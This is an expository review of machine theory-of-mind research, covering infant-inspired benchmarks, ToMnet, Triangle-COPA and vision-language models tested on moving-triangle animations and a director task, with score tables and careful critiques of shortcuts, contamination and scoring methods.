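Gandhi and colleagues tested three main neural networks, one that predicted the next video frame and two that predicted the agent's next action. All three summarised the familiarisation clips as a code for the agent's character, an idea taken from ToMnet, a network that Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues introduced in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). Gandhi and colleagues measured surprise as the largest prediction error at any step of the test clip.

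A year later, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, tested an inverse planning model called HBToM on the same tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct pairs for each system:

| Task | Frame network | Action network (BC-RNN) | Action network (BC-MLP) | HBToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred object | 47.6 | 48.3 | 26.3 | 99.7 |
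| Preferences of different agents | 50.3 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 74.0 | 81.6 | 76.9 | 99.7 |
| Efficient paths | 83.1 | 82.5 | 88.8 | 96.0 |
| Key and barrier | 79.9 | 77.9 | 67.0 | 98.5 |

The 26.3% on Woodward's task is well below chance because that network had mostly learned to predict a place. The other two networks predicted the nearer object in about 70% of the trials, whatever the agent had chosen before. All three had learned the training tasks, so their failure was in combining what they had learned.

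Shortcuts also explain part of the better scores. On the key task, the frame network got 99.7% of the pairs right when there was no barrier, but only 62.9% when the agent needed the key in one ending and not in the other. It tended to predict that the agent would go straight to the object, which is correct only when nothing is in the way. On the part of the efficiency task that compared efficient agents with habitually inefficient ones, it scored 50.1%, because it expected both to move efficiently.

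HBToM assumes that agents have preferences and vary in efficiency, and it updates its estimates of both after every clip. It gives a clip a low overall plausibility if the agent's apparent goal changes, if its efficiency changes, or if a movement is hard to explain at all.

These results showed that a machine could pass the benchmark, but HBToM had an advantage over the frame network. HBToM received the exact positions of the shapes and already contained the rules for walls, keys and locks, whereas the frame network had to learn from video. HBToM's success therefore shows that inverse planning is sufficient for these tasks, but not that a system could learn inverse planning by watching the films.

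Gandhi and colleagues published the benchmark without having tested infants on their films. In 2023 Gala Stojnić and colleagues compared infants with AI models and found that infants expected agents to go to objects, while the models often predicted that agents would go to locations.

### AGENT

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) uses 3D animations in which a sphere, cone or cube moves towards objects past walls, ramps and gaps. Two of its four scenarios resemble Woodward's task and the detour task. In the third, the agent jumps behind a screen, which then falls to reveal either a wall that explains the jump or nothing that explains it. The fourth shows how much effort the agent will make to reach each of two objects separately, then offers the agent both. An agent that climbed a higher wall for the yellow object should choose the yellow one.

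The dataset has 1,920 training trials, all with expected endings, and 480 pairs of test trials. Shu and colleagues had 300 people rate a quarter of the test trials for surprise, from 0 to 100. The average rating was higher for the unexpected ending in every rated pair, and they estimated that one person alone would order 91% of the pairs correctly.

The two systems compared, BIPaCK and ToMnet-G, both received the exact positions of everything in the scene. BIPaCK combines inverse planning with a physics engine, while ToMnet-G, an extended version of ToMnet, learns from the training trials. BIPaCK scored 96% and ToMnet-G scored 90%, which appears close to human performance.

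But on Woodward's task, ToMnet-G got every pair right when the less-liked object was behind the harder obstacle. When both objects were equally easy to reach, it got only 57% or 67% right, depending on the type of trial. It had learned that agents avoid hard obstacles, which predicts the right object in the first case without using the agent's preference.

Shu and colleagues then left some types of trial out of the training. ToMnet-G's accuracy fell to 65% when they withheld one type from a scenario and to 71% when they withheld a whole scenario, while BIPaCK stayed at 94%. In one type of trial, the surprising ending shows the agent passing through a wall. Without training on that type, ToMnet-G got only 5% of the pairs right, so it nearly always rated walking through the wall as the more natural ending. Its earlier score, which was close to the human one, was therefore weak evidence of how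 it would judge situations it hadn't trained on.

*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) applies violation of expectation to video world models, which learn to predict how a scene will continue.

### Vision-language models on Woodward's task

Testers often can't measure a commercial vision-language model's prediction errors, but they can ask it to choose. Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, gave people and models the same two-choice version of Woodward's task. Their films used icons of recognisable things instead of plain shapes. In half of the films, a living actor, such as a girl or a dog, moved to one of two objects. In the other half, a pendulum knocked something inanimate, such as a ball, towards one of the two objects. The objects then swapped places, and the viewer chose which of two pictures came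 next.

The intended answer is that a living actor follows the object and an inanimate one repeats its path. Two hundred adults each watched one film. Eight models each judged all 200 films, using up to ten still frames from each.

Always choosing the same object would give a perfect score for living actors and zero for inanimate ones, so neither score means much alone. The measures used earlier for readiness and skill can combine them. If choosing the same object counts as a hit for a living actor and as a false alarm for an inanimate one, d′ measures how well a viewer treats the two differently. A positive criterion means a leaning towards the same place, and a negative one a leaning towards the same object. Calculated from Treger and Ullman's percentages, the results are:

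| Viewer | Living actor, % correct | Inanimate actor, % correct | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75 | 81 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 | 2.21 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 90 | 1.61 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 94 | 1.22 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58 | 1.20 | −0.40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 50 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48 | 49 | −0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 60 | −0.13 | 0.32 |
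| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41 | 47 | −0.30 | 0.08 |

On average, the models were 98% accurate when asked whether an actor was animate. Treger and Ullman conclude that most of them could recognise a living thing but did not use this to predict what it would do. The four models at the bottom of the table fit this conclusion, since they treated the two kinds of actor much alike.

It doesn't fit Claude Opus 4.6, which had one of the lowest scores for living actors. It chose the same object for 37% of the living actors and only 6% of the inanimate ones, so it clearly distinguished them, about as well as GPT-5.2 did. GPT-5.2's score for living actors was more than twice as high mainly because the two models differed in which answer they tended to give in unclear cases.

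The results provide little evidence about perceiving animacy from movement, because a picture of a dog shows that it is alive before it moves. The correct answer is also partly a convention, because a quarter of the adults expected the living actor to return to the same place, and real dogs sometimes do.

### Choosing between explanations

A two-choice test can also cover why something happened. Triangle-COPA, which Maslan, Roemmele and Gordon introduced in 2015, has 100 questions about the characters in Heider and Simmel's film. In one question, a circle runs up and pushes a small triangle, and a big triangle chases the circle. The system must decide whether the big triangle is angry or wants to greet a friend. Triangle-COPA includes only answers on which several human raters agreed completely, so people score 100% by definition, while guessing gives 50%.

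Each question comes in English and in a logical code that lists events such as "push" and "chase". The test makers have already identified these events, so answering doesn't require recognising a chase from the movement of two shapes. The test has no training data.

Gordon, in *Commonsense Interpretation of Triangle Behavior* (2016), solved 91 of the questions with a program that looks for the most probable set of assumptions that would explain the events. He wrote 136 rules for it by hand and estimated their probabilities himself. In the example, the best explanation is that the circle wants to attack the small triangle, which the big triangle likes:

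| Assumption | Probability |
|---|---|
| The circle has a goal | 0.5 |
| That goal is to attack the small triangle | 0.1 |
| Someone who wants to attack approaches | 0.3 |
| Someone who wants to attack pushes | 0.1 |
| The big triangle likes the small one | 0.2 |
| Someone whose friend is attacked gets angry | 0.9 |
| Someone who is angry gives chase | 0.2 |

Multiplying these gives 0.000054. The number is tiny, but it only has to be higher than the one for the rival explanation. The attack explains the approach, the push and the anger, so the program includes the probability of that assumption only once in the multiplication.

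Gordon stresses that he wrote the rules for these particular questions, so the 91% score doesn't estimate how well the program would do on new ones. Seven of the nine questions it got wrong asked how the characters would feel afterwards, for example after a big triangle pulls two hugging shapes apart. The program looks for causes of what it has observed, and a later feeling can't be a cause. Two questions, including one of those seven, depended on something a character did not do, such as hesitating at a door, which the code leaves out. The remaining question involved too many events for the program to search.

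### Predicting what an agent falsely believes

Triangle-COPA includes anger, fear and affection, but the Baby Intuitions Benchmark and AGENT test only agents' goals, preferences and efforts. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose a benchmark about perception and belief as the next step.

The original ToMnet did cover beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards, to train agents to collect objects in small grid worlds. ToMnet was given several past episodes of a new agent's behavior and predicted the agent's next moves. It could infer a preference from one episode. If the agent had made a detour to reach a distant object, ToMnet predicted that it would do so again.

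To create false beliefs, the experimenters used agents that could see only two squares in any direction but could remember what they had seen. An agent passed its favourite object on the way to a star it had to reach first. When it reached the star, the objects sometimes swapped places. An agent that could see the swap became much less likely to turn back, while one that couldn't turned back as usual towards the place where the object had been.

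ToMnet received the whole grid, including every swap, but its predictions followed the same pattern. The boundary was less sharp because ToMnet predicted that distant swaps would have some effect. The pattern also appeared when ToMnet was trained on episodes without swaps, so it had not simply memorised what agents do after a swap.

Rabinowitz and colleagues take this as an implicit understanding that agents act on their own beliefs about the world. But the simpler rule that agents return to where they last passed their favourite object, unless something nearby has changed, would give much the same predictions. A later replication, reported in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), also predicted the agents' paths accurately. The researchers attributed its success mostly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which was false-belief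 scenarios.

In another experiment, ToMnet learned to predict where an agent would report each object to be. This required training on the agents' actual reports, and Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely have such direct access to one another's beliefs. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) examines what happens when such data are scarce.

Exact answers make these tests easy to score, but they don't show how a system reached them. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) proposes checking tests for language models by giving the model a verified record of what happened at each step. If the model then solves nearly everything, most of the test's difficulty lay in keeping track of events rather than working out beliefs.

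### Twenty-one tasks in a grid world

Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2021), in *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas*, proposed broadening machine tests by borrowing more from psychology. They reviewed 21 tasks for children and animals, covering preferences, perception, intentions, knowledge, beliefs and deception, as candidates for a shared set of grid worlds. Many of these tasks would require the system to act, not just watch.

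The detailed example comes from experiments with chimpanzees. A subordinate and a dominant animal wait on opposite sides of an enclosure while an experimenter hides food and sometimes moves it. The dominant animal's door is open or closed at each stage, so that animal may know where the food is, not know, or be wrong about its location. The subordinate gets a short head start and should go for the food more readily when the dominant animal doesn't know where the food is.

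An animal could pass by following a rule about open doors, without considering what its rival knows. Michelson and colleagues therefore include a version with several lanes and nine conditions in random order, designed so that no single simple strategy works in every condition. Even so, they don't expect any test to show that a system "has ToM", or even that it can infer another agent's preferences. They planned several variants and controls for each task, and in 2021 they were still building the collection.

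## What vision-language models say about moving shapes

A vision-language model can also take the triangle test much as people do, by describing each clip in its own words. In August 2026 Kejia Zhang, Youran Sun and colleagues reported results for nine models in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*. The models attributed far fewer thoughts and feelings to the triangles than people do, and mostly got the theory-of-mind stories wrong. The models were never given the clips as films, so it is hard to tell how much of this is a failure to mentalise.

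### Sixteen frames in one picture

Zhang and colleagues used the 12 Frith–Happé clips in the roughly 20-second versions that Dureux and colleagues had made for marmosets and people. They took 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip, numbered them, and arranged them in a four-by-four grid. Each model received the grid as a single still picture and described what happened in the animation, three times for each clip. The instructions did not mention thoughts, feelings, or the type of clip.

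Neighbouring frames in such a grid are more than a second apart, far longer than the pauses that changed what viewers saw in Michotte's displays. A hesitation or a sudden dash can therefore fall entirely between two frames. The models had to reconstruct the movement from 16 pairs of positions, while people taking the test watch it on film. Zhang and colleagues did not ask any people to describe the grids, so their comparison with human scores cannot separate the effect of being a person or a model from the effect of seeing a film or a picture.

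The researchers chose the grid to save money, after trying several formats on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepts video directly and was not among the nine models. With one clip of each kind, the grid produced scores 86% similar to those for video, using about an eighth of the input. Sending 64 separate frames did slightly better, at 88%. But 16 separate frames reached 80% and 32 only 69%, which is odd if adding frames makes the input more like video. One model's answers to three clips are too few to show that the grid is a fair substitute.

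### The scores

Three smaller AI models, from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, marked the descriptions using Castelli's guide, with intentionality from 0 to 5 and appropriateness from 0 to 3. Like human scorers, they knew each clip's intended label, but they did not know which model had written the description. The human figures come from the ten non-autistic and ten autistic adults whom Castelli's team tested in 2002. Each cell gives intentionality first and appropriateness second:

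| Clips | Nine models (2026) | Non-autistic adults (2002) | Autistic adults (2002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind | 2.31 / 0.94 | 4.3 / 1.7 | 2.9 / 0.5 |
| Goal-directed | 1.97 / 1.98 | 2.4 / 1.7 | 2.4 / 1.3 |
| Random | 0.92 / 2.57 | 0.5 / 1.8 | 0.8 / 1.5 |

Zhang and colleagues state the human means for the theory-of-mind clips. Readers can calculate the other human figures from the distances they report between the models and each group.

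Non-autistic adults' intentionality scores rise by 3.8 points from the random clips to the theory-of-mind clips, while the models' scores rise by only 1.4. The models' descriptions attributed slightly more purpose to drifting triangles than people's did, and much less to coaxing or mocking triangles. A description that mentions only actions can still score 2 or 3 for intentionality, so a tendency not to mention mental states could explain much of the models' low score on the theory-of-mind clips. It explains their low appropriateness scores less well, because describing the coaxing clip as a mere push would still score 2 on Andersen and colleagues' version of the scale. The models averaged 0.94, close to the score for a wrong interpretation.

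Of the nine models, Gemini 3.5 Flash did best on the theory-of-mind clips, scoring 3.08 for intentionality and 1.42 for appropriateness. Grok 4.3 did worst, scoring 1.00 and 0.17. All nine scored lower than the non-autistic adults on both scales.

To compare a model with a human group, Zhang and colleagues treated the two scores as coordinates on a map and measured the straight-line distance between them:

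distance = √[(difference in intentionality)² + (difference in appropriateness)²]

On the theory-of-mind clips, the models' average differed from the non-autistic mean by 2.13 and from the autistic mean by 0.73. On the goal-directed and random clips, it was somewhat closer to the non-autistic mean. Zhang and colleagues stress that these distances to published averages are not diagnoses. The autistic average also poorly represents autistic people in general, because the gap between Castelli's two groups of ten was much larger than in most of the later studies that Wilson combined.

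### Do the human and model scales match?

The AI judges scored intentionality from 0 to 5, as researchers do. The appropriateness scales may differ, because the AI judges marked out of 3 and some researchers mark out of 2.

The 2002 averages appear to be scores out of 2. The non-autistic adults averaged between 1.7 and 1.8 on all three kinds of clip, which would be close to the maximum. If the maximum were 3, those adults would have described triangles bouncing off walls considerably less accurately than the AI models and Andersen's Danish adolescents, who averaged 2.5.

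Suppose the human marks were out of 2. Multiplying them by 1.5 puts them on the models' scale. On the theory-of-mind clips, the models then move further from the non-autistic adults (2.56) and slightly closer to the autistic adults (0.62), so the main result gets stronger. But the order reverses on the other clips:

| Clips | Distance to non-autistic adults: as reported | Rescaled | Distance to autistic adults: as reported | Rescaled |
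|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind | 2.13 | 2.56 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Goal-directed | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Random | 0.88 | 0.44 | 1.08 | 0.34 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the models scored nearer to the autistic mean only on the theory-of-mind clips. Once the scores are rescaled, this is true of all three kinds of clip, so the pattern is no longer specific to mental states. The gap in intentionality (2.31 against 4.3) is the safer result because it does not depend on the rescaling.

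These scores depend on the judges. All three judges came within half a point of the expected scores on 14 examples from Castelli's papers, though they may have seen those examples in training. Zhang and colleagues also corrected a mistake in their earlier instructions, which had told the judges what score to expect for each clip, based on the human averages. The correction lowered the models' intentionality score on the theory-of-mind clips from 2.46 to 2.31. Leaving out the scores that judges gave to models from their own company did not change the median for any kind of clip. But no person scored the nine models' descriptions, so nobody knows how closely human scorers would agree with the judges.

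### Numbered, reversed and single frames

Models might have scored low because they could not tell the order of the frames in the grid. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the whole test with and without numbers on the frames. Each model's median intentionality score should be highest for the theory-of-mind clips, lower for the goal-directed clips and lowest for the random ones. Five of the nine models showed this pattern when the frames were numbered, and none did when they were not.

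The average score for the theory-of-mind clips barely changed, though, rising from 2.25 to 2.31. In two of the five models, GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, the median for those clips rose from 2 to 3. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.0 Pro stayed at 3 and scored the clips in the right order because their scores for the other clips fell. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, half-point changes broke a tie. Knowing the order of the frames helped some models tell the clips apart but did little to enrich their accounts of the coaxing and mocking. Four models did not score the clips in the right order either way.

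Two further controls used four of the models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. In one, Zhang and colleagues reversed the frames without telling the models, so that the frame numbered 1 was really the last. In the other, they showed a single large frame from the middle of the clip and said that it came from a short silent animation. The scores are again intentionality and appropriateness:

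| What the four models saw | Theory-of-mind | Goal-directed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 frames in order | 2.65 / 1.08 | 1.96 / 1.83 | 0.98 / 2.19 |
| 16 frames reversed | 2.56 / 1.06 | 1.96 / 1.67 | 0.81 / 2.35 |
| One frame | 1.96 / 0.73 | 1.98 / 1.25 | 1.48 / 1.00 |

Reversing the frames made almost no difference to the models' intentionality or appropriateness scores. The intentionality result is unsurprising, because people who watched the 1944 film in reverse still saw the shapes as persons. The appropriateness result is more informative, because those viewers told different stories, so a model that followed the events should have described the reversed clips in ways that no longer fitted the script. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have matched patterns of movement without following how one event led to another. However, the models had mostly missed the story in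 the original clips, so their appropriateness score of 1.08 had little room to fall.

With a single frame, the models reached about three quarters of the intentionality score they got with all 16 frames on the theory-of-mind clips. Details visible in a still picture, such as two triangles close together near a box, seem to have prompted much of the language about purposes. The other 15 frames helped by raising the score for the theory-of-mind clips by 0.7 and lowering it for the random clips by 0.5. The random clips scored higher with only one frame because the models told stories about triangles that were just drifting.

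These controls are rough, because the models described each clip only once instead of three times. The comparison with the controls also uses a baseline of 2.65 for intentionality on the theory-of-mind clips, although the four models' individual scores in the main results average 2.44. That difference is larger than the effect of reversing the frames but smaller than the effect of showing only one frame.

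### The director and the hidden block

Zhang and colleagues also tested the same nine models with a task based on the Director Task, which Boaz Keysar and colleagues introduced in 2000 to study whether people take account of what someone else can see. In each of 12 computer-generated scenes, three coloured blocks of different sizes stand on a table. A figure called the director stands on the far side, and a partition hides one block from him. If the largest block is hidden from him and he asks for "the largest block" to be moved, he must mean the medium one. Choosing the hidden block is an egocentric error because it treats the director as if he could see everything the model sees.

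Zhang and colleagues asked each model, in separate questions, which blocks the director could see and which block to move. The models answered the first question correctly 71% of the time and the second 12% of the time, choosing the hidden block in 78% of cases. When a combined question made them state what the director could see before choosing, they picked the right block 59% of the time.

| Model | Triangles: intentionality / appropriateness | What the director sees (of 12) | Block to move (of 12) | Block to move, after stating what he sees (of 12) |
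|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.08 / 1.42 | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.00 / 1.33 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.92 / 1.17 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 2.92 / 0.92 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.67 / 0.92 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.17 / 1.08 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.83 / 1.00 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.25 / 0.42 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.00 / 0.17 | 7 | 0 | 6 |

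Seven of the models took two easier versions, one without the partition and one with the director on the model's own side of the table. All seven chose correctly at least 11 times out of 12, so the errors do not come from trouble with words like "largest". Adding a fourth block made little difference to the original errors. Most of the models could work out what the director saw but did not use that information unless the question led them to.

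To compare the models with people, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the score for choosing the block from the score for knowing what the director sees. The models' average gap was 0.59, compared with about 0.44 for non-autistic adults, 0.34 for autistic adults and 0.59 to 0.72 for children and adolescents in earlier studies. Non-autistic adults were the closest adult group for eight of the nine models, whereas on the triangles the autistic group was closest for all nine. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have no single human-like profile.

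The gap is a poor measure of ability, though, because a model can have a small gap by failing both questions. Kimi K2.6 is closest to the non-autistic adults, with a gap of 0.42, but it never chose the right block. Gemini 3.0 Pro answered everything correctly, so its gap is 0, which is closest to that of the autistic adults, a match that Zhang and colleagues recognise is meaningless.

The correlation between the two tests has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues ranked the models by their gap and by their distance from non-autistic adults on the triangles, and the rankings correlated at −0.19. With nine models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant. Ranking the models instead by how often they chose the right block after stating what the director saw gives a correlation of about 0.50. Models that did better on the blocks tended to have more human-like scores on the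 triangles, but this isn't significant either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 10 out of 12 on the blocks and had the second-lowest score on the triangles, so a model can do well on one test and poorly on the other, but nine models are too few to show whether this is usual.

### Can the models see the movement?

A model that cannot track the triangles will fail to describe coaxing even if it understands what coaxing is. Ying and colleagues' March 2026 test of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the PHASE clips left the same doubt about whether errors come from tracking the motion or from understanding it. Simpler motion tests help separate the two because they require little or no inference about minds.

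Point-light displays show a moving person as only a few dots at the main joints, and people easily recognise walking or dancing in them. *Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that were current in September 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The models had to choose which of three labels fitted the movement. For 158 actions by a single person, their accuracy ranged from about 34% to 41%, compared with 33% for guessing. Two human participants scored 93%.

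The format again makes the result hard to interpret. The models received eight consecutive frames, each only 128 pixels square. At 30 frames a second, they cover about a quarter of a second, which is too short to show much of someone sweeping a floor. Zhang's grids, by contrast, cover the whole story but leave out the fast movements.

Models have some of the difficulty even with a still picture. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) gives examples in which an early version of Gemini 2.0 described a single point-light frame as a constellation. Later versions recognised the body much better, but in October 2025 a 20-degree rotation disrupted the answers of all three models shown, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

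Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, tested more basic abilities, such as judging an object's speed, direction and path in simulated scenes. In their results, from June 2025, the models detected motion relatively well, but almost all of them were close to guessing when telling paths apart. They also did better when a few frames were enough to answer than when they had to combine consecutive frames. This resembles the strong effect of a single frame in Zhang's controls. People were near-perfect or much more accurate than the models on all the perceptual tasks.

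The models tended to judge blue objects as faster than green ones. This bias could make a model misjudge which of two triangles is catching up with the other, and so whether one is chasing the other. Gao, Pi and colleagues also gave smaller sets of questions to o3, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These newer models compared sizes in still scenes as well as people did, but had improved little at judging how long a movement lasted.

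These results make it a serious possibility that the nine models that described the triangles did not detect the movement, but they cannot prove it because they all come from older models.

### Real people and newer models

Films of real people offer more clues than animations of triangles, including faces, posture and surroundings. In 2025 Leyla Isik, one of the researchers behind SocialGNN, and her colleagues at Johns Hopkins University compared people with more than 350 AI models on three-second clips of two people. Volunteers rated the clips on questions such as whether the two people faced each other and whether the interaction seemed pleasant, according to Popular Science's *AI still can't beat humans at reading social cues*. The researchers tested how well each model predicted these ratings. The volunteers largely agreed with one another, and the models did not match them.

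Language models, which read human-written captions instead of watching the clips, generally did better than image and video models. This would make sense if seeing the interaction was harder for the models than reasoning about it, although Isik pointed out that the captions already described a lot. Most of the models were openly available, and some were several years old. The study left out OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models at the time, so its results are weak evidence about systems in use at the end of 2026.

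Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, provide much newer scores. In October 2026 they published 522 questions about photographs and real videos whose answers are implied and not directly visible, such as why someone stops running after a bus. They gave models the video itself where possible, and otherwise up to 500 frames. An AI judge marked the answers. The table gives the percentage correct for people and some of the 25 models:

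| | All questions | Videos | Social questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1 | 91.9 | 89.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 | 51.1 | 46.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6 | 47.9 | 36.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6 | 36.5 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6 | 34.8 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 32.6 | 29.6 | 31.8 |

The only one of Zhang's nine models included here is Gemini 3.5 Flash, which did best on the triangles. Newer models did clearly better than it, but even GPT-6 Astra answered only about half as many social questions correctly as people did. Social questions were the hardest of the four types for 21 of the 25 models. The low scores on videos also suggest that giving a model hundreds of frames would not be enough for it to match people on the triangles.

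Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to perception, such as missing a decisive detail or misjudging which way someone faced, and 41% to a failure to infer something not shown, such as a motive or an earlier event. Only 5% came from faulty reasoning about facts the model had got right. If wrong descriptions of the triangles have a similar mix of causes, better perception would correct many of them but leave a large share. That similarity is a guess, because real scenes require knowledge of objects and customs that plain triangles do not.

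Models released in autumn 2026 are much better at simple questions about still pictures, but not fully reliable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, published on 24 November, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions in text and still images. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to answer four versions of a question correctly every time. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

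Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these than with errors on text. The 73% is partly a result of how Kelly and colleagues built the exam, because they used only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. Three of those five, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, had also described the triangles. None of the questions involves motion, but a grid of 16 small frames is also a still picture, and a model has to read every frame correctly before it can connect them.

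*HumanSightBench* (2026), also from November, has 2,876 questions that people find easy, including some on following moving objects, and it also found consistent weaknesses in current models. A fair repeat of the triangle test would therefore first ask each model where the triangles went, and count its description of their thoughts only for the clips it had followed correctly.

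## What a machine's score would show

Suppose a vision-language model receives the coaxing clip and writes that the red triangle is coaxing the blue one to go outside. Five premises lead from that sentence to the conclusion that the model attributes intentions:

1. Nobody can describe the clip correctly without representing mental states.
2. The model received the motion.
3. Its answer came from the clip and not from published descriptions of it.
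4. The human scoring scale keeps its meaning for a machine.
5. The attribution also guides the model's predictions and actions.

The conclusion means that something in the model represents what the red triangle wants the blue one to do, and that this representation affects the model's answers. It leaves open whether the model has experiences. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) take a similar view in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They treat acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it, but add that a model's answers can still reveal that a skill is hollow.

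### Cues that go with a story

A model could learn that two triangles near a gap in a box, one moving back and forth, usually go with the word "coaxing". It would then get the story right without representing what either triangle wants. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) reports a similar worry that language models may be able to solve the tests they are given without simulating anyone's mental states.

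In *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) gave 37 models 100 questions about people's intentions and 241 about what a doll could see from another side of a group of cans. Every model beat chance on the intention questions, and the best came close to people, but none beat chance on the doll's view. Across models, the two scores were unrelated. The researchers suggest that models can pick up intentions from links between surroundings and actions, without taking anyone's point of view. However, the intention questions used realistic scenes and the doll questions used laboratory arrangements, so part of the difference may come from how familiar the pictures were.

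People rely on cues too. They notice when a triangle heads straight for something or points at another triangle, and any inference about a triangle's wishes has to start from something on the screen. A viewer who uses cues may therefore still be making inferences. An experimenter can distinguish inference from reliance on movement alone by keeping the movements the same and changing something that affects what a triangle knows. A viewer who relies only on the movements will give the same answer to both versions. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) applies this idea to written stories designed so that a model could not succeed by copying a word, favouring the latest information or recognising a familiar plot.

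### Describing pictures that aren't there

Models sometimes describe pictures they have never received. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested four models on six benchmarks of images and videos, with and without the pictures. Without them, the models described an image anyway and reasoned from the description. In every case, their accuracy without the pictures was more than half of their accuracy with them.

Lucky guesses among listed answers may account for some of this, and a free description rules out such guesses. But a model trained on text about such films may still describe a chase or a fight based only on the words "short silent animation". The models in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* did use the pictures, since their scores changed when they were given only one frame, but the reversed-frame control doesn't show whether they used the motion.

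The simplest control is a blank film, but a model has more trouble detecting a plausible film that is the wrong one. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a model trained to decline when it received a blank image, an unrelated one, or a plausible one that was not the image in question. After training, the model no longer made up answers about blank images, and its remaining errors mostly involved plausible wrong images. It also sometimes declined when the image was right. A tester could show a film in which the red triangle never opens the door, then ask why it did. A model that had followed the film would object to the question.

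### Answers already in print

Researchers have used the Frith–Happé animations since 2000, and many papers list the stories they depict. A model that recognises a red triangle, a blue triangle and a box may only have to choose one of those stories. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same problem for written tests, many of which were probably in GPT-4's training data. But a model that recognises a test may still work out the answer, as a psychologist who knows the literature would.

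Small alterations can show whether a model depends on a familiar pattern. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed stories that GPT-3.5 had passed. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 99% probability that she believes it contains chocolate. These are its probabilities for the same answer after each change, when the answer should no longer be chocolate:

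| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would think the cat was in the basket. But it also predicted, with a probability of 99%, that Mark would think the cat was in the basket, although Mark had moved it himself.

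Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than the average score. A machine that gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails on 213 × 261 averages above 99%, yet it has probably not learned to multiply. The comparison works best if the altered story requires only the skill being tested. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story step by step and found that models often missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model can miss that inference and still handle beliefs correctly once told what Sam has noticed.

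The 2023 results come from an old model. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, in case newer models had trained on the originals. They found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, handled the changes better. They attribute the improvement to the models finding the right solution more reliably, and see no sign of a new kind of reasoning about minds.

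A tester could compare scores on the published triangle clips with scores on new clips that tell the same stories and have never been online. If people do equally well on both sets and a model does much worse on the new one, the model's score on the published clips was partly due to familiarity with them.

### A human scale applied to a machine

A person who writes "coaxing" to describe an animation has probably coaxed people and been coaxed, and is unlikely to have read hundreds of papers about these animations. A scorer can't safely assume either of these things about a model.

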